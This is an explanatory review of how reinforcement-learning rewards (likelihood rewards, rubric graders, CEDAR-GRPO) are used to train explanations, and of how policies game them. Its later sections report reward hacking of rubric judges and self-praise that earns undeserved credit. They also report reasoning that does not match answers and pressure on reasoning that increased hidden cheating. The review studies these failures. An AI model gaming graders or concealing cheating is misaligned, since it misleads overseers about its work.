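Tang and colleagues beat imitation on proofs with JEPO, using models of 8 and 70 billion parameters and roughly ten times as much training. But when they removed JEPO's direct training on the reference text, progress stalled at a worse level. Much of the improvement on long texts therefore came from training on the text rather than from rewarding the reasoning. This is a problem if the reasoning is supposed to be the explanation, because the policy can raise the score while explaining less.

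### Is the reference worth matching?

If the trusted text is an expert's account of why ATAD2B changed, it may be wrong, and a second expert may have written a different one. If it is wrong, a policy that reasons its way to the true mechanism would lose reward for every step that makes the expert's wording less likely. Even if the expert is right, the reward depends on phrasing. VeriFree's results improved slightly when Zhou and colleagues supplied several equivalent answers to each mathematics problem, but nobody can list every way of wording an explanation.

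Training directly on the reference can also teach the model to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning. Zhou and colleagues give the example of reasoning that ends in "7 apples" when the right answer is 6. The simpler form of JEPO still trains the model to write "6" after it, whereas VeriFree gives such reasoning almost no weight. JEPO's multi-sample version reduces this problem by weighting each sample by its share of the group's total probability. In the AARS example, the weights would be 0.8 and 0.2. But the weights always add up to 1, so the model still learns to state the reference even when all the reasoning in a group is bad. Tang and colleagues warn that training directly on the reference can make the model memorize it regardless of the reasoning.

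Using an observation as the trusted text avoids the dispute between experts, because a measurement doesn't depend on anyone's theory. But a question such as "why did ATAD2B rise?" already contains the observation. The policy can write "ATAD2B rose" in its reasoning, after which "ATAD2B rises" is nearly certain. To prevent this, researchers have to withhold the observation. The method then becomes held-out prediction with the policy as its own interpreter, and it has the weakness of an interpreter that trains alongside the policy.

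### Putting the prior back

A likelihood reward has no term for the prior, which is why the two-hypothesis example ended with a single hypothesis. The penalty for moving away from the starting model can supply one. Earlier, we saw that the best policy under a reward r and a penalty of strength β is proportional to p(y)e^{r(y)/β}. If the reward is the log-likelihood, this becomes

$$q(H) \;\propto\; p(H)\,P(E \mid H)^{1/\beta}$$

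At β = 1, this formula is Bayes' rule, with the starting model's probabilities as the prior. Tang and colleagues similarly prove that JEPO, with a penalty of this strength on the reasoning, is a lower bound for a model whose reasoning comes from the frozen starting policy. A smaller β counts the same evidence more than once. The table applies the formula to the three explanations from the discussion of Bayes' rule, assuming that the policy initially writes them in proportion to their priors.

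| Penalty β | Direct regulation | General stress response | Made-to-fit story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.5% | 71.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 43.6% | 54.5% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 49.3% | 30.8% | 20.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 0.03% | 99.6% |

Tang and colleagues used β = 0.001, and Zhou and colleagues used no penalty. Such settings are reasonable for mathematics, where the reference answer is correct and any reasoning that reaches it is acceptable. For explanations, they would favor the made-to-fit story. Real training runs rescale the rewards and stop early, so they won't reach exactly these shares, but they move in the same direction.

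*Generative flow networks* aim for the posterior directly. They learn to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward, instead of concentrating on whichever object scores highest. With R(H) = p(H)P(E | H) as the reward, one way to train them is to minimize

$$\big(\log Z + \log q(H) - \log R(H)\big)^2,$$

where the network learns the number Z along with q. In the two-hypothesis example, R is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for stress and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for slower division. The error is zero for both only when Z = 0.5 and the policy writes them 80% and 20% of the time. This is the same target as the penalty with β = 1, but the squared error can also use hypotheses that came from elsewhere, such as a biologist.

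Tang and colleagues describe an older method, by Hoffman and colleagues, that samples from the posterior without training a network to do so. It uses a few steps of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly proposes new samples and accepts or rejects them. The method filters its samples with an explicit reward, so in practice it still needs a way to check the answer.

A policy that samples from the posterior would still mention slower division in about two of every ten explanations, and a biologist could then look for an experiment that separates it from stress. GRPO with a weak penalty would have eliminated it. But the prior here is the starting model's probability of writing an explanation, which depends not only on how often cells behave that way, but also on the explanation's length and how often similar sentences appear in the training data. The posterior also covers only explanations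 that the model can write, so sampling from it doesn't solve van Fraassen's bad-lot problem.

### Rewards without a reference answer

Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose with the probability that the model gave to the reference answers (a correlation of 0.82), but somebody had already marked those answers as correct. Without reference answers, a policy rewarded for confidence in its own answers can become more confident in a false explanation just as easily as in a true one. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' review of earlier work concludes that rewards based only on confidence tend to lead to reward hacking or a loss of diversity, and generally can't outperform rewards based on correct answers.

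A model's own probabilities can still help in mathematics. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, a method that treats the most common answer among the model's attempts as correct raised the average score from 40.9% to 50.4%, compared with 52.6% for training with an exact checker. The most common answer is a useful guide there because mistakes tend to produce many different answers, while correct calculations tend to agree. Explanations of ATAD2B, by contrast, might well agree on "a general stress response" because the phrase fits almost anything.

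*CellDuality* tests consistency instead of confidence. It pairs each task with a reverse task and rewards the policy when the second recovers what went into the first. The model represents a cell as a list of its most active genes, in descending order. There are four tasks:

| Task | Reverse task that supplies the reward |
|---|---|
| Predict a cell's gene list after a drug or a genetic change | Identify the drug or change from the prediction |
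| Write the gene list of a given cell type | Identify the cell type from the list |
| Name a cell's type | Fill in hidden genes, given the others and the named type |
| Predict whether a drug works on a cell | Fill in hidden genes, given the others and the prediction |

The reward for the first two is 1 or 0. For the others, it is a version of the Jaccard index that gives more weight to the most active genes. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model was first trained to imitate worked examples by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, including examples of the reverse tasks. It was then trained with GRPO for 200 steps without labels.

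On drug responses in an unfamiliar dataset, *CellDuality* reduced the distance between predicted and real cells from 0.045 after imitation training to 0.038. Training with the true answers reached 0.025, so *CellDuality* closed about a third of the gap. On liver cells, its accuracy in naming cell types rose from 95.8% to 96.3%, compared with 97.2% when trained with true labels. The largest gain was in naming cell types in another unfamiliar dataset, where its F1 score rose from 57.2% to 78.1%, though a specialist model scored 88.7%.

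Consistent predictions can still be wrong. If the policy swaps the effects of two drugs and its reverse task swaps them back, every reconstruction succeeds even though every prediction is wrong. The imitation stage makes this failure unlikely because it teaches both directions on real cells. A more probable shortcut is to include something in the prediction that gives the answer away. If the policy has to predict a cell after AARS is silenced, lowering AARS in the list may be enough to identify the change. That part of the prediction is correct, but the reward then doesn't depend on what happens to ATAD2B. The written reasoning affects the reward only through the prediction.

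The text descriptions of a network's activations that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained work on a similar principle, and their reward is also a likelihood in disguise. It is the negative squared distance between the activation h and its reconstruction from the description z:

$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$$

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a fixed spread, this is the log-likelihood of h given z, up to a constant and a scale factor. The description z is the hidden variable, and the activation h is the trusted observation. The descriptions often add false details that fit the general theme, as one would expect without a strong prior. For a text about a dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims are more likely to be true if they recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

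They also tested some descriptions by intervening. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line suggested that the model planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the edit worked only about half the time. A description written in a private code could earn the same reconstruction reward, but changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in it would probably not change the rhyme to match.

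## Can a rubric capture what makes an explanation good?

A likelihood reward depends on the wording of the trusted text. A rubric avoids this by listing what a good answer should contain, and the judge checks the policy's answer for those things, however they are worded.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists into a training signal. For a prompt x and an answer y, the reward is

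$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. If the only criterion is "the final answer matches the known one" and a program checks it, this is the ordinary RLVR reward. Gunjal and colleagues used four kinds of criteria: essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) and pitfalls (0.9). A pitfall is a mistake that the answer should avoid.

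Consider two answers to the question of why silencing AARS changed ATAD2B:

- *Stress answer*: "Cells without AARS run short of loaded alanine carriers. This probably switches on a stress programme that changes ATAD2B. Silencing the stress sensor as well would test the idea."
- *Invented answer*: "The AARS enzyme sits on the ATAD2B gene and holds it in check. Losing AARS therefore changes ATAD2B but not the genes that AARS doesn't sit on. A stress programme would have changed those genes too. Deleting the stretch of DNA where AARS binds would test the idea."

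A biologist might write the following rubric for them.

| Criterion | Weight | Stress answer | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the steps from the loss of AARS to the change in ATAD2B | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Says why ATAD2B changed when some other genes did not | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Gives a reason to prefer this explanation to a rival | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Proposes an experiment that could prove it wrong | 0.3 | yes | yes |
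| Avoids presenting a guess as a fact | 0.9 | yes | no |
| **Reward** | | 2.2/3.6 = 0.61 | 2.7/3.6 = 0.75 |

The invented answer wins, and adding the word "probably" would raise its score to 1. All five criteria describe good habits of explanation, but none contains a fact about AARS. If the biologist adds a sixth, essential criterion, "fits the fact that AARS works outside the nucleus", the stress answer leads by 0.70 to 0.59. But if the invented answer also includes "probably", it scores 0.78 and wins again, because points for good form can outweigh a fatal error in a weighted sum. The biologist could prevent this by giving zero to any answer that fails the sixth criterion, but would have to foresee the error first.

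Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating from 1 to 10. This worked better than the weighted sum, whose weights they found hard to tune. But it doesn't answer Aizawa's question of how to weight Harman's criteria, because the judge applies weights that nobody has written down.

### Who writes the rubric?

Experts are the obvious choice to write the criteria, but they are expensive. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 20,000 medical prompts, which would need roughly four times as many criteria at the same rate.

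Rubrics can require less expert time if the same criteria suit every prompt. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to rewrite search queries, intended for use in finance. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades. The researchers condensed those explanations into four weighted criteria, then checked the judge's scores against expert grades before training on them. Their reward combined the rubric with an automatic measure of search quality. It differed among the answers in 44% of GRPO groups, compared with 6.5% for a yes-or-no reward, so the model could learn from many more groups.

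Explanations probably need more specific criteria than that. When Gunjal and colleagues used one generic list for all prompts, it did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. They therefore had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, usually after showing them a reference answer. One experiment separates the value of the rubric from that of the reference. The table gives its HealthBench scores after training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

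| What the judge used | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating, no rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Physician-written rubrics gave 34.8%, about the same as the best model-written ones. The first column matters more for an unexplained observation, because nobody has a reference answer. The rubric added eight points in that column, which is encouraging, but HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and testing in the main comparison. In a separate comparison on a multiple-choice science exam, training with rubrics was up to a relative 7% better than training with overall ratings.

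Chen and colleagues describe many other ways to obtain criteria, including comparing good answers with bad ones, collecting past errors, and extracting requirements from survey papers or court judgments. They also cite evidence that a poor rubric can make a judge less accurate.

### Learning to plan research from published papers

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) took the rubrics in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* from scientific papers. They trained a model to write research plans, not explanations, but plans are similarly hard to grade because testing one is slow and expensive, and several different plans may be good.

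The procedure for each paper has four steps:

1. A language model, Llama 4 Maverick, reads the paper and writes up to three training examples. Each contains a research goal, 15 requirements for a good plan, and a summary of what the paper's own researchers did.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 keeps the ten best requirements from each and selects one example.
3. The policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, sees only the goal and writes eight plans.
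4. A frozen copy of the untrained policy grades the plans, with the requirements and the summary in front of it.

The grader is no more capable than the initial policy, but it has information the policy lacks. In one example, the goal is to improve the instructions that language models read before using software tools. Some of the rubric's requirements repeat the goal, such as that the method be fully automatic. Others are not stated in the goal, such as that the method must decide when to stop revising the instructions.

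Models of this size were too lenient as graders, so Goel and colleagues told their grader to list a plan's weaknesses first. For each requirement, the grader also had to check the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific, having no overlooked flaws and not wasting effort. A requirement counted as met only if that part broke none of the guidelines.

In early runs the plans grew much longer. A longer plan is likely to touch on more requirements, and judges tend to favor length anyway. The researchers therefore let the policy reason for as long as it liked but limited the final plan to 750 words:

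$$r = \frac{\text{requirements met}}{\text{all requirements}} - \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the plan is too long or wrongly formatted} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A plan that meets eight of ten requirements earns 0.8 at 750 words but −0.2 at 751, and no plan over 750 words can earn more than zero.

A model was trained on 6,872 goals from machine-learning papers, and 25 experts then compared its plans for 100 new goals with those of the untrained model. Three experts judged each goal, and each had 45 minutes per goal, for a total of 225 hours.

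| Question put to the experts | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better meets the stated requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which investigates more thoroughly? | 72.5% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

The average overall rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. All three experts preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the untrained model's plan for 2. Three people who each independently favored the trained model 70% of the time would all prefer its plan for about 34 goals and the untrained model's plan for about 3. So the experts clearly favored the trained model overall but agreed little about which particular plans were better.

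The low score for feasibility probably comes from the grader. During training, the frozen copy rated the plans as more and more economical, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated them as less and less economical. The two graders' overall scores also diverged after about 120 steps, an early sign that the policy was exploiting its grader. The researchers kept the version from step 100.

The experts rated 84% of the requirements as at least necessary for a good plan, so a typical rubric of ten includes one or two that they did not rate as necessary. A requirement taken from one paper may also reflect that paper's solution. In the software-tools example, the rubric requires a method that imitates how people learn tools by trial and error, so a plan that solved the problem differently would lose credit. Likewise, a rubric extracted from a paper that attributes the ATAD2B change to a stress programme would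 penalize an explanation based on slower cell division, even if the paper were wrong.

Tests on a smaller policy with four billion parameters give another reason for caution. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the policy's plans met 12.0% of requirements before training and 29.7% after. Summaries of what researchers had done in the papers met only 24.1%. Goel and colleagues explain that Llama 4 Maverick left important details out of the summaries, which is plausible. But it means that a vague account of a successful project can score lower than a detailed plan that nobody has tried. Both parts of the grading helped the policy, whose score after training fell to 20.9% without the requirements for each goal and to 19.8% without the general guidelines.

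Goel and colleagues also trained models on medical papers and on preprints from eight fields. Relative improvements were 12–22%, as graded by a jury of three leading models. No human experts checked these results. In machine learning, where experts also graded, the jury's agreement with them was modest (a Cohen's κ of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

### Ratings before and after the experiment

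Nobody carried out any of the plans, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge, so the experts were making a forecast when they said which plan would lead to better results. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) provides evidence on how good such forecasts are. The study recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for research on language models, 19 written by human experts and 24 by a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers were randomly assigned ideas within their chosen topics, without knowing the source. They spent an average of 103 hours on each idea and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know the source either then rated the finished projects, using the same 1-to-10 scales that other reviewers had used to rate the ideas before they were carried out.

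| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the work began, the AI ideas were rated significantly higher than the other ideas on all four measures. Afterwards they were rated lower on all four, though with only 43 projects this difference could be chance. The AI ideas' ratings dropped more than the other ideas' ratings on every measure, and these differences were statistically significant. Ratings before the work were mostly only weakly correlated with ratings afterwards, and for AI ideas the correlation for excitement was moderately negative.

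This does not refute the co-scientist result. Goel and colleagues compared two sets of AI-written plans, so a general tendency to overrate AI ideas would have raised the ratings of both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model. But rubric training rewards qualities that readers can see on the page, so they may overrate the trained model's plans more than the untrained model's. The weak link between early and late ratings is a problem for any rubric grader, which also has to score ideas before anyone has tried them.

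### A reward for abduction

Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, come closest to rewarding abduction itself. (Several of them also wrote the survey *Wiring the 'Why'*.) Their reward is the average of three scores:

$$R = \frac{r_{\text{cor}} + r_{\text{cov}} + r_{\text{dir}}}{3}$$

- *Correctness* is 1 if a program finds that the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.
- *Coverage* is the share of the details in the observations that the reasoning addresses. A judge lists the details and marks each one.
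- *Directionality* is 1 if the reasoning goes from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if it assumes an explanation and argues back to the evidence, and 0.5 if it is mixed.

The judge, gpt-oss-120b, reads the question and the policy's reasoning but not its final answer. Coverage and directionality amount to a two-item rubric that applies to every prompt.

In one test question, Brad gazes into a fountain and walks away whistling, and the model must choose whether he made a wish with a penny or on a shooting star. A model trained only on correctness chose the star. Its explanation was that tall buildings hid the sky, so Brad must have seen the star reflected in the water, and that this rare sight made him happy. The model trained on all three scores chose the penny, because people often throw coins into fountains.

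Salimi and colleagues use this case to show what their method improves, but it also exposes a gap in the reward. The shooting-star story accounts for the gazing and the whistling, and it moves from the evidence to an explanation. It would probably get full marks for coverage and directionality, totaling 0.67. A right answer with careless reasoning could get as little as 0.33. In a GRPO group with two answers of each kind, the wrong answers would receive an advantage of +1 and the right ones −1. The star story is bad because it makes unsupported assumptions, which Norton would call evidential debt, and neither score penalizes them.

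Rewarding directionality so strictly is also odd. It discourages a model from choosing an explanation first and then bending the evidence to fit, but Peirce's schema includes the step "if A were true, C would be unsurprising", which runs from the explanation to the evidence. To compare the stress programme with slower cell division, a model has to suppose each in turn and work out what would follow.

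The researchers trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on seven kinds of task. In four, the model assesses or chooses explanations or evidence, such as picking the likelier cause of an everyday event. In the other three, it produces a missing fact or works out a hidden rule, such as the one behind a cipher. The researchers then tested the models on 11 tasks not used in training.

On average, scores rose by 7.4 points over the untrained models and by 2.7 points over models trained on correctness alone, so most of the improvement came from ordinary RLVR on abductive problems. The largest gain was in solving murder mysteries, where one model rose 30.8 points, from 26.4% to 57.2%. Training on correctness alone brought that model to 56.4%.

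The extra points may not be specific to abduction. Four of the 11 tests were controls that don't require it, such as working out where an object is in a long story. For the two models whose training the researchers studied in most detail, coverage and directionality added an average of 2.8 and 4.0 points on the controls, compared with 1.9 and 3.3 on the other seven tests. Perhaps these rewards mainly train a model to read the question carefully.

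The two scores also worked much better together than separately. Adding only one to correctness raised the average by 0.2 to 0.5 points, while adding both raised it by 2.2 points in one model and 3.5 in the other. Repeated runs would show how much of this gain is due to chance. The choice of problems mattered too, since correctness-only training on general reasoning tasks left both models slightly worse than before.

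Salimi and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A language model scored the reasoning on seven measures, but the reward included only two of them.

| Measure | Untrained | Correctness only | All three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers several explanations | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.53 |
| Rules out rivals | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| Notices an error and changes course | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
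| Uses prior probabilities | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1.37 |
| Coverage | 33.1% | 39.1% | 52.9% |
| Directionality | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.60 |

Training on correctness alone made the model consider fewer explanations, while the full reward made it consider and reject more, as inference to the best explanation calls for. But the measures are based on what the model wrote, and a model can mention a weak explanation just to reject it. Salimi and colleagues left the other measures out of the reward partly because padding and hedging would raise some of them too easily. They also warn of circularity, because a language model judged the reasoning in both training and testing, and they recommend human checks.

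CEDAR-GRPO's training problems all had known answers that a program could check, and every version of the reward it tested included correctness. Nobody knows the right answer for the ATAD2B change, so only coverage and directionality would remain. The stress programme, slower cell division and the invented AARS binding could all get full marks on both. CEDAR-GRPO shows that practice on solved problems can improve abduction on new ones, but it doesn't provide a way to check answers to unsolved ones.

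### When written reasoning becomes a performance

Scoring for coverage and directionality rewards the text in which a model works out its answer. That text is useful partly because it may show how the model reached its answer, and rewarding the text for how it looks can make it useless for that purpose.

Leaving the reasoning unrewarded also has a drawback. In *OwkinZero*, Bigaud, Cabeli and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions about biology and drug discovery, rewarding only the answer and its format. To check whether the reasoning matched the answers, they showed a judge the reasoning alone, asked which option it implied, and compared the judge's answer with the model's choice.

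Models trained on one kind of question became more accurate, and their reasoning still matched their answers. Models trained on a mixture of questions became even more accurate, but their reasoning often matched their answers much less well. One model was asked whether blocking the protein CHEK1 would disturb the gene AURKA. It found no direct evidence for a link and concluded that the answer was B, "No", but then answered A. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture got 99% of such drug-target questions right, so something other than its stated reasoning must have produced many of its answers. It may have learned a pattern in the questions that has little to do with biology.

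Rewarding reasoning that a judge finds convincing could favor assertive wording. Bigaud and colleagues also asked judges to choose between pairs of reasoning texts, and noticed that the judges seemed to prefer assertive ones without words like "maybe". CEDAR-GRPO's measures instead count expressions of uncertainty as a good sign. A policy could satisfy either preference by changing a few words, as with IBE-Eval's measure of hedging.

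Penalties on reasoning can backfire in the same way. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The pressure cut talk of cheating by 61%, but signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of cheats that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

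In mathematics, one can avoid this by scoring only the final answer, but an explanation is itself the product, so something has to score its text. Goel and colleagues offer a reasonable compromise, in which the grader reads only the finished plan, not the reasoning that precedes it. A verifier for the AARS question could likewise score the final explanation and ignore the working. The working might still become unreliable, but the reward would no longer push the policy directly to disguise it. CEDAR-GRPO's judge, by contrast, reads the working.

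The finished explanation may still not describe how the policy reached its answer. If a biologist has only the text, this matters a great deal, because a well-argued explanation will seem more trustworthy than it is. It matters less if the biologist can silence AARS together with the stress sensor, because that experiment tests the stress explanation even if the policy guessed the answer before writing the explanation.

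## How do models exploit rubric graders, and what reduces it?

Even if the judge reads only the finished explanation, the policy can learn what the judge credits too easily. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a policy's apparent progress comes from this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own weighted rubric. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak model, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers against the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect the reward.

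On answers from the untrained policy, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both fields. In medicine, the weak judge gave undeserved credit on 10.3% of all criteria and withheld deserved credit on 6.8%. The panel accepted only about a quarter of the medical criteria at that stage, so the weak judge passed roughly one in seven unmet criteria and failed roughly one in four met ones. These errors were systematic, whereas random errors of that size would only have slowed training.

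### How much of the new credit is false?

Mahmoud and colleagues compared versions of the policy 25 training steps apart. For each criterion, let N be 1 if the training judge credits it now but did not credit it 25 steps earlier, and 0 otherwise. Let J be 1 if all three panel members reject it. With w for the criterion's weight, the *exploitation rate* is

$$\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}.$$

Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria in the policy's explanation of the ATAD2B change, with weights 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and the whole panel rejects the second. The exploitation rate is then 0.7/2.0, or 35%.

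| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the credit the policy was learning to earn was false. In science, this was true from the first measurement. Larger policies had the same problem. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the false-credit rate in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

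The rate can rise without the policy finding more tricks. If the policy gains ten deserved credits and five false ones in one period, then two deserved and five false in the next, the rate goes from 33% to 71% with no increase in false credit. This probably happened to some extent, because real progress stopped. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept climbing.

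The same pattern appeared on HealthBench, which uses physician-written criteria. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

### What does the judge get wrong?

The four runs produced 53,447 false credits. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the logical form of each mistake, then sorted the descriptions into three groups. The AARS examples here are invented.

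| Mistake | Share | Criterion | Answer that gets credit anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | Explains why ATAD2B changed and why another named gene did not | Explains only the change in ATAD2B |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | States that cells without AARS run short of loaded alanine carriers | "Losing AARS puts the cell under stress" |
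| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Names the sensor that detects unloaded carriers | Names a sensor that detects misfolded proteins |

The second mistake is especially damaging in explanation tasks. If a response doesn't say why losing AARS would stress a cell, the judge fills in that step and gives the policy credit for the completed explanation. A policy trained this way could learn to leave out the steps a reader needs.

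The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the mistakes come from the difficulty of checking criteria, not from the quirks of one model.

### When the rubric rewards worse answers

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a bad answer if the rubric leaves out what is bad about it. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and compared its answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. When the panel had the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model lost:

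| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Some of this probably comes from the judges' instructions, which were to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. That standard is sensible for medical advice but not neutral. No human compared the two sets of answers. The effect also varied in size, and on HealthBench prompts the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24.

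The likely cause is that rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 rubric criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to including content such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, while 8.6% went to being correct or leaving something out. Training raised the share of content criteria that the policy met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

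The imbalance is hard to avoid, because one can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it might mislead. It also rewards long answers. Suppose a rubric gives 0.09 to each of ten facts and 0.10 to "contains no false statement", and each claim the policy makes has a 90% chance of being true. An answer with five claims is free of errors 59% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 12% of the time. This difference lowers the longer answer's average score by 0.047, so the longer answer still scores higher on average if it covers even one more of the ten facts.

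As the answers to a given prompt met more of the content criteria, they contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false stayed about the same. The policy can therefore produce more false claims without becoming more error-prone.

In inference to the best explanation, a policy could exploit the grader not just through length but by listing every hypothesis it can think of, without choosing the best one. For the AARS question, it could list the stress programme, slower cell division, an accidental hit on a neighbouring gene and AARS sitting on the ATAD2B gene. The answer would score well because it would include whichever of these the rubric's author had in mind.

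### Timing the discovery of a planted bias

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known weakness in the grading, because it is hard to study how a policy discovers a weakness that nobody has identified in advance. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against the rubric, and a second adds 0.5 to the reward if the answer has a chosen feature. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed format.

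The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. They dated the onset of hacking to the step where the total reward had diverged from the first judge's score and the planted feature had become common among high-scoring answers. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset.

| Planted preference | Dataset | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
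|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases of blessing | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer has it, so a value above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers. On both datasets, the policy discovered features with higher odds ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often appears in good answers, ordinary training makes it more common, which gives the policy more chances to discover that the judge rewards it. The explanation is plausible, though it rests on only six runs. If it is right, overrating a phrase like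 "a well-documented stress response" is risky for a biology judge, because good explanations also use the phrase.

Policies usually exploited the feature quickly once they had found it. Use rose by at least 40 percentage points in the next 100 steps for every feature except the fixed format. Qwen3-4B produced that format only 66% of the time even when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

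The damage also varied with the type of bias. Training without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with a bias towards blessings or particular words left the score at 43.2 or 44.4, slightly above where it started, while a bias towards self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

### Credit for claiming to be correct

In CHERRL, policies took hundreds of steps to discover self-praise. A policy can discover it with much less searching if earlier training has already taught it the habit. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports this with a judge that had no planted bias.

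A larger model, the teacher, first wrote answers to science questions. It could see the rubrics and was instructed to score as highly as possible. A smaller model, which never saw the rubrics, learned to imitate these answers and was then trained by reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. Its answers increasingly included claims that they were correct, complete or well organised. When asked to derive a formula from statistical physics, it wrote that it had presented the derivation, that every section was clearly labelled and that the response met the rubric. It got full marks, while a model that actually wrote out formulas for the same question got 0.648.

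By step 600, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers. Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, telling it to ignore such claims and quote the text that met each criterion. The average score over all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

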